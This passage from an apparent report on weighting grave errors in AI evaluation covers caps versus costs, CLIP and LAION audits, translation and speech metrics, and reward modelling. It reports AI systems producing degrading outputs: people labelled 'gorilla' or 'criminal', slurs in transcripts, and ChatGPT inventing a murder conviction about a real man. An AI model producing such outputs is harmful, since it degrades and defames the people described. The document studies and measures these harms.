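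*Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends the method to many classes. One version caps the total error rate for a class, so like a class weight, it treats labelling a photo of a person "gorilla" the same as labelling it "statue". Another version caps the rate of a single confusion. A developer could require that the app label no more than one in a million photos of people "gorilla", and minimise a weighted sum of the other errors.

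Tian and Feng tested only the version for whole classes. In a simulation with three classes, they capped the error rates of two at 5 percent and 1 percent. Ordinary classifiers exceeded these caps, while the new algorithms kept the rates close to the caps by making more errors on the third class. The algorithms did less well on records of 302 people with dementia or normal cognition, where the caps were 10 percent and 2 percent. Several versions exceeded the caps until the researchers added synthetic examples to the training data.

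The theory guarantees only approximate control, which improves as the data grow. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for unequal errors, warns that a classifier can meet a cap on the sample used to tune it and still have a real chance of exceeding it in the wider population. The review describes a method that sets a stricter threshold so that the cap holds with high probability. Even so, to be 95 percent confident of meeting a cap of one in a million, a developer would need to test the classifier on about 3 million photos of people without it producing a single insult.

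### The cost implied by a cap

A cap seems to avoid putting a price on an insult, but a developer can usually work out a price from it. Suppose that a service holds 10 million photos of people and 100,000 of gorillas, and that the classifier sorts them into five bands by how gorilla-like they look. The figures are invented:

| Band | Gorillas | People | Gorillas per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
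| B | 30,000 | 3 | 10,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 5 | 4,000 |
| D | 8,000 | 10 | 800 |
| E | 2,000 | 9,999,980 | about 0.0002 |

The app can either show "gorilla" on a whole band or leave the whole band blank. A cap of one in a million allows 10 insults. Under this cap, the app does best by labeling bands A, B and C, which correctly labels 90,000 gorillas and insults exactly 10 people.

A developer who used costs could make the same choice. Let a missing gorilla label cost 1 and an insult cost *K*. Labelling band C gains 20,000 and loses 5*K*, so it is worthwhile if *K* is below 4,000. Labelling band D gains 8,000 and loses 10*K*, so it isn't worthwhile if *K* is above 800. Any cost between 800 and 4,000 therefore leads to the same labels as the cap. The same calculation works for other caps:

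| People the app may insult | Bands labelled | Gorillas labelled | Implied cost of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | above 20,000 |
| 2 | A | 40,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 5 | A, B | 70,000 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| 10 | A, B, C | 90,000 | 800 to 4,000 |
| 20 | A, B, C, D | 98,000 | below 800 |

With finer bands, each range would narrow towards a single number. The one-in-a-million limit, though it sounds strict, implies a much lower cost here than the earlier abstention example, where an insult was 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary blank. A developer who accepted the 100,000 ratio would leave all five bands blank.

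The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *O* be the total cost of a classifier's ordinary errors and *R* the number of people insulted by its output.

1. Choose a cost *K* for an insult, and find the classifier with the lowest *O* + *K* × *R*. This is the expected-cost rule.
2. Start with *K* at zero and raise it. The number of insults falls. Stop when it equals the cap.
3. Any other classifier that meets the cap insults no more people than this one. If it also had lower ordinary costs, its total in step 1 would have been lower, and the rule would have chosen it.
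4. The classifier from step 2 therefore has the lowest ordinary costs of all those that meet the cap.

Step 2 assumes that the number of insults reaches the cap exactly. In the example, a cap of 7 would fall between two rows of the table. The app could then label a random two fifths of band C, and the implied cost would be exactly 4,000, at which labelling the band and leaving it blank are equally good. Randomising is seldom necessary when the probabilities vary smoothly from photo to photo. Tian and Feng prove that, for continuous data and caps that some classifier can meet, the match between caps and costs holds if and only if some set of finite costs also produces a classifier that meets the caps.

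The match has limits. If the app already insults fewer people than the cap allows, the cap changes nothing and adds no cost. Caps on several classes can conflict so that no classifier meets them all, although an app that may leave photos blank can always meet a cap on insults. In the table, a cost just above 20,000 has the same effect as a cap of zero, but only because the bands are so coarse. If some photos carry ever smaller risks, no finite cost rules out all of them.

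### Behaviour and justification

A developer who sets the cap at 10 people doesn't have to believe that a few thousand sorted gorilla photos make up for an insult. A motorist who drives carefully to the cinema accepts a small risk of killing a pedestrian. An economist could calculate an implied price of a life from the trip, but the motorist wouldn't necessarily run someone over for that price. The motorist may think that drivers owe pedestrians a certain amount of care and may otherwise go where they like. A developer can likewise see the cap as the care that a company owes to the people in its users' photos. The equivalence means that the two developers' apps behave alike, but the developers may have different reasons.

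The choice between a fixed cost and a cap matters when circumstances change. Suppose the service becomes popular with zoo visitors, and every band now holds ten times as many gorillas but the same number of people. With a fixed cost of 2,000, the app would start to label band D, because each insult there now comes with 8,000 correct labels, and the number of insults would double from 10 to 20. Under the cap it would stay at 10, and the implied cost would rise to between 8,000 and 40,000. The cap prevents extra convenience from justifying more insults, which is roughly what Kant's objection requires.

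A cap does worse than a cost when the classifier improves. Suppose better training data cut the number of people in bands A to D from 2, 3, 5 and 10 to 1, 1, 2 and 6. With a cost of 2,000, the app would still label bands A to C, and insults would fall from 10 to 4. With the cap alone, it would label band D too and still insult 10 people. The improvement would only increase the number of gorillas labelled. This is hard to reconcile with a duty of care, since a careful company would presumably take such an easy chance to insult fewer people.

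A developer can combine the two by giving the insult a finite cost and capping its rate as well. In Tian and Feng's formula, the cost of a capped error is

(*w* + *λ*)/*π*

where *w* is the weight that the developer gives the error anyway, *λ* is the extra weight needed to meet the cap, and *π* is the true class's share of all photos. When the cap isn't binding, *λ* is zero and the developer's own weight still discourages insults. This seems better than using either method alone, although the developer then has to defend two numbers.

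### Who sets the cap

The appeal to a duty of care doesn't explain why the cap should be one in a million instead of one in ten million. If the reason is that a lower cap would remove too many useful labels, the developer accepted some insults for the sake of convenience after all when choosing the cap. If the reason is that the company must do the best it can, the cap should be zero, because the company can always leave photos unlabeled. The developer could instead ask how often a careful person sorting the photos by hand would make the same mistake. For the gorilla label, that is probably almost never, so this standard also amounts to a ban.

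The developer also has to decide how to define the cap. A cap of one insult per million photos allows 10 insults among 10 million photos but 1,000 among a billion, so more people can be insulted as the service grows. A single cap would also allow all 10 insults to fall on Black people. A separate cap for each group would protect a small minority as strictly as a large majority, whereas an average cost gives less weight to insults against smaller groups. But testing separate caps would take about 3 million photos of people from each group, labeled by group.

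Orwat and colleagues focus mainly on who makes such choices. They examined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which left many decisions about acceptable risk to private standards bodies and to the companies that build the systems. In their view, science can explain what causes harm to fundamental rights but can't determine how much harm is acceptable, and a company that makes this decision will weigh other people's rights against its own profits. They want legislatures to decide after public debate that includes the people affected.

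A parliament is unlikely to vote on the error rate for "gorilla", let alone for thousands of other pairings. It might be more practical for a public body to cap a few grave errors and for companies to set and publish their own caps for the rest. A company should publish the implied cost next to each cap, because few people can tell whether one in a million is strict, but many could judge whether sorting 4,000 photos is worth one insult.

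Even a cap that everyone accepts doesn't settle what the company owes the 10 people it insults. They can fairly say that the 9,999,990 correct results did nothing for them. If dignity has no equivalent, no payment can fully make up for the insult. The company can still apologise and correct the label, as Google did for Alciné.

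## What accuracy scores miss

A developer who has chosen a cost or a cap for grave errors still has to find out how often the system makes them. Accuracy doesn't measure that rate, and an ordinary test set is usually too small to estimate it.

### Two models and 50,000 images

Suppose a company tests two image classifiers on the same 50,000 images. Model A makes 5,000 errors, all of them ordinary. Model B makes 4,500, but five of those are grave, such as labelling a person "gorilla". B is more accurate, at 91 percent to A's 90. But if an ordinary error is assigned a cost of 1 and a grave error a cost of 10,000, A's total cost is 5,000 and B's is 54,495 (4,495 + 5 × 10,000).

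B makes 505 fewer ordinary errors than A but makes five grave ones, so A is better if a grave error is more than 101 times as bad as an ordinary one. The company can therefore prefer A without accepting the figure of 10,000. Someone who thinks a grave error is only 50 times as bad should choose B.

The five grave errors lower B's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. They are also few enough for luck to matter. If the two models made grave errors equally often, all five would still come from B one time in 32. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that B makes grave errors more often, but poor evidence of how much more often.

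A's clean record is weaker than it looks, too. If a model makes a grave error at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if A makes no grave errors on 50,000 images, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 60 in a million. At that rate A would average three grave errors in a test of this size, and its expected cost would be about 35,000 instead of 5,000. The same rule gives the 3 million trials without a grave error needed to confirm a cap of one in a million.

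Photos of tulips don't help measure how often a model labels people as gorillas, so only the relevant test images count. If 1,000 of the 50,000 images show Black people and the model mislabels none of them this way, its error rate for Black people could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service with 100 million such photos could insult people 300,000 times. The test images also have to resemble those in real use, since 3 million studio portraits would reveal little about errors on blurry snapshots.

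An incidence test looks for specific bad outputs instead of averaging over all outputs. The tester picks cases in which the error could happen, and often deliberately includes the offensive label among the model's options. The result usually doesn't estimate how often the error occurs in everyday use, but a few hundred or a few thousand images can be enough to expose a problem.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP

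OpenAI published such a test of CLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text matches a picture. A user can give CLIP any list of labels to choose from, with no further training. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave it 10,000 photos of faces and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender. The others were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

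CLIP put 4.9 percent of the faces in one of the four non-human classes. The rates differed greatly by race, and the crime labels followed another pattern altogether:

| Race in the photo | Non-human label (%) | Crime label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
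| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

A tester who had looked only for crime labels would have concluded that white people had the most to complain about.

The model also put 14 percent of people aged 20 or under in a non-human class. When the researchers added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given any of the seven offensive labels fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent. For people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent. The model and the photos were the same, so the list of labels had caused many of the errors, and any developer who writes a new list can reintroduce them.

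### More data, higher accuracy and more insults

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, asked what happens to such errors when a model learns from more data. They compared models with the same architecture as OpenAI's. One had learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web, and another from a successor with about 2.3 billion. The test photos were 597 portraits in which everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Each model chose among eight labels, "human being" and OpenAI's seven offensive ones. The table also gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes:

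| Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | All faces labelled "human being" (%) | Black men labelled "criminal" (%) | Black women labelled "criminal" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million | 73.9 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION, 2.3 billion | 75.4 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| OpenAI's private data, 400 million | 75.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |

With more data, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points while the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose more than fivefold. The models in the last two rows differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet, but one labelled Black men "criminal" nearly four times as often as the other. A company choosing between them by accuracy would have had no hint of this difference.

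It is less clear that size was to blame. The larger collection also had a higher share of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions (0.344 percent, up from 0.298), and its makers had loosened the filter that checks whether a caption fits its image. Comparing a single pair of models can't separate these causes. A later study by Al Sahili and colleagues found more gender and racial skew in models trained on the larger collection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) interpreted that finding as a sign that the data's composition matters more than its size.

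### The forced-choice objection

Birhane and colleagues' models had to give every face one of eight labels, seven of which were offensive. Choosing at random would produce "human being" 12.5 percent of the time, and the models chose it 9.4 to 18.6 percent of the time. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so the only harmless label may have been a poor match for reasons unrelated to race. In a photo app, "criminal" would have to score higher than "man", "face" and "T-shirt", and the app could also leave the photo unlabeled. The 77.4 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an app would insult Black men.

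The objection is weaker against comparisons between models, because all three used the same list of labels, but it still applies. Across all faces, the share with some offensive label rose only from 81.4 to 90.6 percent when the data grew. Much of the jump in "criminal" for Black men therefore probably came from replacing other offensive labels, such as "suspicious person", which is about as insulting. The solid finding is that models with similar accuracy can distribute insulting labels very differently.

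The objection applies less to OpenAI's own test, since most faces had a fitting label among the fourteen. *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing better training data, repeated that test and found a much lower rate, with its best models putting at most 0.1 percent of the faces in any subgroup in a non-human class. A high rate is evidently avoidable, although 0.1 percent is still 1,000 in a million. Models from the same project also misclassified 20.7 percent of the Black men in one set of faces as women, so a low rate of one error did not guarantee a low rate of another.

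*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairer design. The model chooses from a dataset's ordinary labels, such as "chef", plus an extra one that may be negative ("criminal"), positive ("hero") or neutral ("person"). A right answer is always available, and the positive labels help show whether a model applies insulting labels to one group in particular or just tends to pick vivid words. The researchers found bias in all four models they tested. One, ALIGN, was far more likely to label men "genius" than women. However, the main charts rescale each model's results to run from 0 to 100, so they show how the groups rank but not the actual rates, which a developer would need to compare with a cap.

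Other recent audits have examined training data instead of outputs. Girrbach and colleagues used software to mark and describe the people in LAION-400M, and found that men and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related text more often than chance would predict. How often words appeared with men and with women in the data predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on it. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled the 2024 re-release of that larger collection and estimated that 50 to 60 percent of the faces were white. Such audits can explain why a model makes an error, but they don't measure how often it does. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2021 test on the leading commercial models of 2026.

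One reason may be where this research appears. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of AI research, found 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 48 of which studied representational harm. Forty-three of the 77 appeared at conferences on ethics and fairness, 29 at conferences on language processing, and only 5 at machine-learning conferences.

### Evidence that most errors are mild

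The strongest evidence against worrying about accuracy comes from a paper on borderline cases. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kabir Kang and Stephen Mussmann (2026) start from the observation that a mistake matters less when people disagree about the right answer. If annotators split 6 to 4 on whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible. If they agree 10 to 0, a wrong answer is a plain failure. The cost of misclassifying a comment therefore depends on the vote:

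cost = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

A cost-weighted error rate is the total cost of a classifier's mistakes divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. If all mistakes had the same cost, this would be the ordinary error rate.

On 1.8 million online comments, a simple word-counting classifier had an error rate of 5.3 percent but a weighted cost of only 1.8 percent, so the average comment it got wrong carried about a third as much weight as the average comment. Weighted cost was also lower than the error rate in the other tasks, but by less. For spotting injured turkeys in photos, the error rate was 6.7 percent and the weighted cost 4.2 percent. For telling wild plants from cultivated ones, they were 11.7 and 10.4 percent.

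Weighted cost and plain error also ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. Judged by these costs, a developer who chose the most accurate model would seldom have chosen badly. The F2 score, a popular alternative that gives more weight to catching toxic comments than to avoiding false alarms, would have been a much worse guide. Its correlation with weighted cost on the comments was 0.02.

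Weighting each training example by its cost lowered the weighted cost by 14.5 percent for the turkeys, raised it by 6.6 percent for the plants and barely changed it for the comments. Focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight in training, failed badly at its stronger settings, with the model giving nearly every case the same answer. Kang and Mussmann attribute this to focal loss playing down examples the model classifies with high confidence, which tend to be the clear cases with the highest costs.

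### Why agreement is a doubtful measure of insult

These results are reassuring about borderline comments, but the costs measure how clear a case is, not how serious it is. A comment that all ten annotators find mildly rude gets the same cost as one in which all ten recognise a racial slur. The costs also cover a narrow range. With ten annotators, a unanimous vote gives a cost of 2.40 and a 6–4 vote gives 0.34, a ratio of about 7 to 1. One error can count as 10,000 times as bad as another only if the vote on the other comment is almost exactly even.

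The bigger problem arises when only a minority sees the insult. Suppose ten people vote on whether the tag "costume" demeans the couple in a religious wedding photo. The two who belong to the religion vote yes and the other eight vote no. The majority makes "not demeaning" the correct answer, so a system that lets the tag through has made no error. A system that objects to the tag has made an error with a fairly high cost of ln(9/3), or 1.10.

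If members of the religion make up 2 percent of annotators, about 82 percent of randomly chosen panels of ten will include none of them. Such a panel would probably vote 10 to 0 that the tag is harmless. The method would then raise the cost of objecting to the tag to 2.40 and treat the insult as one of the clearest harmless cases.

Kang and Mussmann warn that unanimous agreement can reflect shared bias, and that a company could excuse failures that affect groups with few annotators by calling them ambiguous. They recommend a diverse pool of annotators and a check on whether low agreement goes with membership of a protected group. That check would catch the 8–2 vote but not the 10–0 vote, which contains no disagreement. A language model's stated confidence is no substitute for human votes. In a sample of 500 comments, costs from a model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with costs from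 people's votes.

The comments also involve a different kind of error from the gorilla label, because a classifier that misses a toxic comment fails to flag someone else's insult, while a photo app that calls a person a gorilla produces the insult itself. The finding that most mistakes are mild probably holds for photo apps as well, since they confuse terriers far more often than they degrade people. But a model whose mistakes are mostly mild can still make severe ones, as in the example of models A and B, where 99.9 percent of B's mistakes were mild.

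### Severity weights in translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation already weight some errors more heavily than others. Under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and rate its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators do this for news articles. They gave minor errors a weight of 1, except for minor punctuation errors, which got 0.1. Major errors got 5, and hopelessly garbled passages got 25.

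The weights changed the results. One human translation from English to German came last of ten in the official evaluation, behind seven machine translations, but third under MQM, behind only the two other human translations. Detailed error marking by professionals therefore revealed a difference in quality that the simpler ratings had missed.

But the weights have little to do with harm. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished the systems. They dropped the usual "critical" level because they expected annotators to disagree about where it began. An invented slur would have a weight of 5, the same as any other major mistranslation. This is sensible for comparing systems that translate news, where slurs are rare, but it makes the score nearly useless for detecting insults.

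Other versions keep the critical level but give it different weights. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) describes a test of four sets of weights, in which the researchers compared the rankings from two random samples. The correlation was 0.27 with weights of 1, 5 and 10, but only 0.05 with 25 for a critical error. A set of 1, 3 and 9 did no better, so a heavy top weight isn't the only cause of unstable rankings. Still, the researchers again chose the weights for their stability.

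*LQM* (2026), a recent scheme modelled on MQM, uses 25 for a critical error and divides by the length of the text:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total weight / number of words))

One critical slur in a 100-word text gives a score of 75, the same as 25 minor slips. In a 1,000-word text, the same slur gives 97.5. In a 20-word message it gives zero, so a second slur can't lower the score further. Dividing by length makes sense for typing errors, which accumulate as a text grows, but correct text elsewhere doesn't make an insult milder.

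Part of the difficulty is that W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error's severity by its effect on "the usability of the text". A notice containing a slur may still tell readers when the office opens, so the slur might not be rated as severe.

Translation researchers have therefore built separate tests for errors of this kind. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) call severity an "overlooked aspect" of evaluation and count profanity added in translation among the errors that can be catastrophic for users. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) similarly criticises most evaluation for not separating "venial and critical errors". A common method is to search translations for words on a list of toxic terms. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) counts only toxicity absent from the original, so the test doesn't penalise a system for faithfully translating an insult.

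Word lists find slurs but miss demeaning pairings, and rare errors remain hard to sample. In *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation* (2024), testers tried to provoke critical errors. Toxicity was the most common kind they found, and with spoken input it depended on the speaker's accent or pitch. To build the dataset *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), researchers had a language model insert slurs and other abuse into correct German translations, because such models rarely produce openly toxic errors unprompted. Planted slurs can show whether a detector works, but they don't measure how often translation systems produce toxic errors on their own.

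### Speech recognition

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, point out that this rate counts a slur and a harmless homophone equally. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, found an example in a children's video, where software transcribed "strong and brave like Heracles" as "strong and rape like Heracles". The full phrase has nine words, so the error rate is 11 percent, the same as if the software had written "grave".

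Ramesh and colleagues collected about 7,000 videos from 24 children's channels, along with transcripts from Google's and Amazon's speech recognition software. For Ryan's World, a channel with 1,437 videos in the set, they counted 9 highly inappropriate words in Google's transcripts and 383 in Amazon's. They didn't check every word against the audio, so some may be genuine, but few children's presenters use such words. The software often gave these errors high confidence scores, so a simple confidence threshold would have missed many of them.

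Such errors can also affect a particular person. In March 2025 Apple's software mistranscribed a car dealer's voicemail to Louise Littlejohn, a 66-year-old Scottish woman. BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* reports that the text asked whether she had been "able to have sex" and called her a "piece of [expletive]". The caller had probably mentioned the sixth of March. Littlejohn was shocked at first, then found it very funny. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology, thought the noisy phone line explained the poor transcript, but said the bigger question was why the software output that kind of content.

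Some systems also invent whole sentences. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on more than 13,000 recordings from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of the inventions were harmful, for example violent, so roughly one recording in 260 produced a harmful invention. An invented ten-word threat in 10,000 words of speech would raise the word error rate by 0.1 percentage points.

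Teleki and colleagues note that speech recognition systems invent text more often for people with aphasia and people who stutter, and that some of this text is degrading. They propose reporting a "harmful hallucination rate" separately, which would be an incidence test. They also object to leaderboards that average word error rates over unrelated test sets, because an average can hide the speakers for whom a system fails.

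### Whether accuracy misses grave errors systematically

The claim that accuracy systematically misses grave errors can mean two things. The first is true, because accuracy doesn't depend on which wrong answer a system gives. A bigger test set doesn't help. With 50 million images instead of 50,000, a company would know the accuracy of models A and B very precisely but would still rank B first. Word error rate has the same defect.

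Accuracy is an unreliable guide to grave errors, but the evidence doesn't support the other reading as a general rule, that more accurate models tend to make more of these errors and choosing by accuracy therefore selects for insults. The larger LAION model fits that reading, but it is only one comparison, with a contestable list of labels and a change in data quality. Kang and Mussmann's rankings point the other way, though their costs can't represent a grave insult. Better recognition should also usually reduce confusions of every kind, including the worst.

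Accuracy is probably most useful when a system is poor. A classifier that gets half its photos wrong will most likely insult someone, and making it more accurate overall will help. When two systems are both good, a one-point difference in accuracy is very weak evidence about errors that occur once in 100,000 photos.

### What a single weighted score hides

Replacing accuracy with total cost fixes the ranking of A and B, but the total hides how many errors of each kind a system made. A total of 15,000 could come from one insult and 5,000 ordinary errors, or from no insults and 15,000 ordinary errors. The first system is a decent labeller that degraded someone once, while the second gets 30 percent of the photos wrong. Readers who would set a different cost for an insult can't work out their own ranking from the total alone.

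Adding up different harms can also hide who suffers them. In OpenAI's test, CLIP gave a non-human or crime-related label to 30.8 percent of Black faces and 30.4 percent of white faces. A developer who weighted all seven labels equally would have concluded that CLIP treated the two groups alike, although it gave Black faces a non-human label more than twice as often as white faces.

A weighted score is also much noisier than accuracy, because a handful of events determines most of it. If a test produces five grave errors, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 per test. B's measured cost was 54,495, but its long-run average could therefore be anywhere from 21,000 to 121,000. A company that reports the cost to the last digit overstates how precisely it is known.

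It is better to publish the components of a score than the combined score alone. For each named grave error, a company can report how often it occurred, in how many relevant trials, and for which groups, alongside ordinary accuracy and whatever cost the company uses. Readers can then apply their own costs and see whether zero errors were found in 3 million trials or in 300. The same applies to chatbot scores that add up points from a long list of requirements.

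Separate counts still cover only the errors that somebody thought to name, so in any test, testers should also show ordinary outputs to people from the groups depicted and ask them what is wrong with the outputs.

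## Unequal costs in language models

A photo app picks from a fixed list of labels, so its developer can at least write down the confusions that would insult someone. A language model writes free text and can degrade a person in more ways than anyone could list. Its developer therefore has to assign costs to descriptions of answers, such as "falsely accuses a real person of a crime", and a person or another program has to judge which answers fit each description.

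### An invented murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the reply, which was that Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The story was right that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and these details would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

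noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It argues that OpenAI broke the European rule that companies must keep personal data accurate, and wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the story and adjust the model. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing.

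Lawsuits haven't set a dollar value for such errors either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that the radio host Mark Walters lost his case over an invented embezzlement accusation, partly because he couldn't show that the journalist who read it believed it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue claims that Google's Bard had falsely accused him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal (2026), but she has not decided whether Google is liable. Dignitary harm depends less on a reader's belief than a defamation claim does. Holmen knew that the story about him was false and still found it deeply troubling.

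### Describing errors instead of listing them

A model that chooses each word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 could write 10^250 different answers of 50 pieces, too many for a developer to add up one by one under the expected-cost rule. Instead, the developer samples some answers and has a person or a second model check them against a short list of described errors, each with its own cost.

The checker needs facts as well as the text because, as with a demeaning pairing, the same words can be accurate about one person and a grave error about another. "A court convicted him of murder" is an example.

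When an error is rare, even a good checker raises many false alarms for each error it catches. Suppose one in 10,000 answers about people contains a false accusation, and the checker catches 99 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the harmless answers. In a million answers, it would flag 99 false accusations and about 10,000 harmless answers. Blocking everything it flagged would therefore lose about 100 harmless answers for each false accusation stopped, which is worthwhile only if a false accusation is more than about 100 times as bad as a lost answer.

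The developer also can't read the probability of an accusation directly from the model, the way a photo app can with the label "gorilla", because the same accusation can be worded in countless ways. The developer can estimate it by sampling answers, but, as with photos, confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers about the same person, none containing the accusation.

### What a choice between two answers records

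After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

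*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When A wins a comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127.

Suppose answer B misstates a birth year in one comparison and invents a murder conviction in another, and the rater picks answer A both times. The two records are identical, and if the gap in score between A and B is the same, so is the loss. The formula reflects which answer is better but not by how much, just as cross-entropy treats the wrong labels "statue" and "gorilla" the same.

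With many raters, the gap measures how much they agree. If 95 percent reject the wrong birth year, the best-fitting gap is ln(95/5), or 2.9. If 99 percent reject the murder story, the gap is ln(99/1), or 4.6. The murder story then counts as about 1.6 times as bad, even if every rater thinks it is 10,000 times as bad.

Ranking the possible answers would be enough if the model could always tell which one was bad. When it can't, how much worse the bad answer is also matters. Suppose an answer about someone has a 99 percent chance of being correct and a 1 percent chance of being a false accusation. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and the accusation scores −4.6, answering averages 0.94 and is better than declining. If the accusation scores −10,000, answering averages about −99 and declining is better.

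### Margins

Some developers ask raters how much better the preferred answer is and add a margin *m* to the loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) − *m*)))]

With a margin of 3, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.127, and the gap must reach 5 to bring the loss back to 0.127. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used this method for Meta's *Llama 2*. Their raters chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and the set with larger margins ran from 3 down to 0. Margins helped the reward model compare clearly different answers, though large margins could hurt its performance on similar ones.

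Four grades are too coarse for grave errors, since "significantly better" has to apply whether the worse response muddles an explanation or invents a murder. A developer could instead set margins using a list of error descriptions. But a margin only shifts the required gap by a fixed amount, as a class weight does in a large network, and its influence may likewise fade if training keeps widening all the gaps.

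### A separate limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) score harm separately from helpfulness. Raters compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below it.

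Training then maximizes the language model's reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. It does this by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a factor *λ*, from the reward. *λ* rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, so the limit determines how heavily cost counts against reward. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

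This is a big improvement on a single score, but it has two weaknesses for grave errors. First, the cost model also learns from comparisons, so it still doesn't measure how much worse a murder accusation is than a rude remark. Second, the limit applies to an average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in a paper on a successor method, *Rectified Policy Optimization*, which prevents very safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. If safe answers count as zero in the example, the average rises to 0.5 and exceeds the limit. A developer worried about false accusations would still want a separate cost model and limit for them, because under a general limit on harm, a reduction in swearing can offset an increase in invented crimes.

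### Negative points

Rubrics specify more explicitly how much each error counts. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model checks which ones an answer meets. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

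Negative points let an expert penalize one mistake more than another, but only within a narrow range. Suppose a rubric for biographical questions had 40 positive points and took off 10 for a false accusation. An answer that met every positive criterion but invented a conviction would score 75 percent. A plainer answer with 28 points and no accusation would rank below it, at 70 percent. Extending the scale to −10,000 would fix the ranking but make the average score very noisy, so it seems better to fail any answer that makes an error listed as grave.

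*HealthBench* also includes a score for the worst of several answers to the same question. This score is more informative than the average for rare errors, but it would also miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

### Firm boundaries and weighed values

AI companies also write documents that set out how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company reorganised in October 2026, sets firm boundaries within which models should serve what people value. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is meant to treat these as absolute limits on its actions and to weigh almost everything else case by case.

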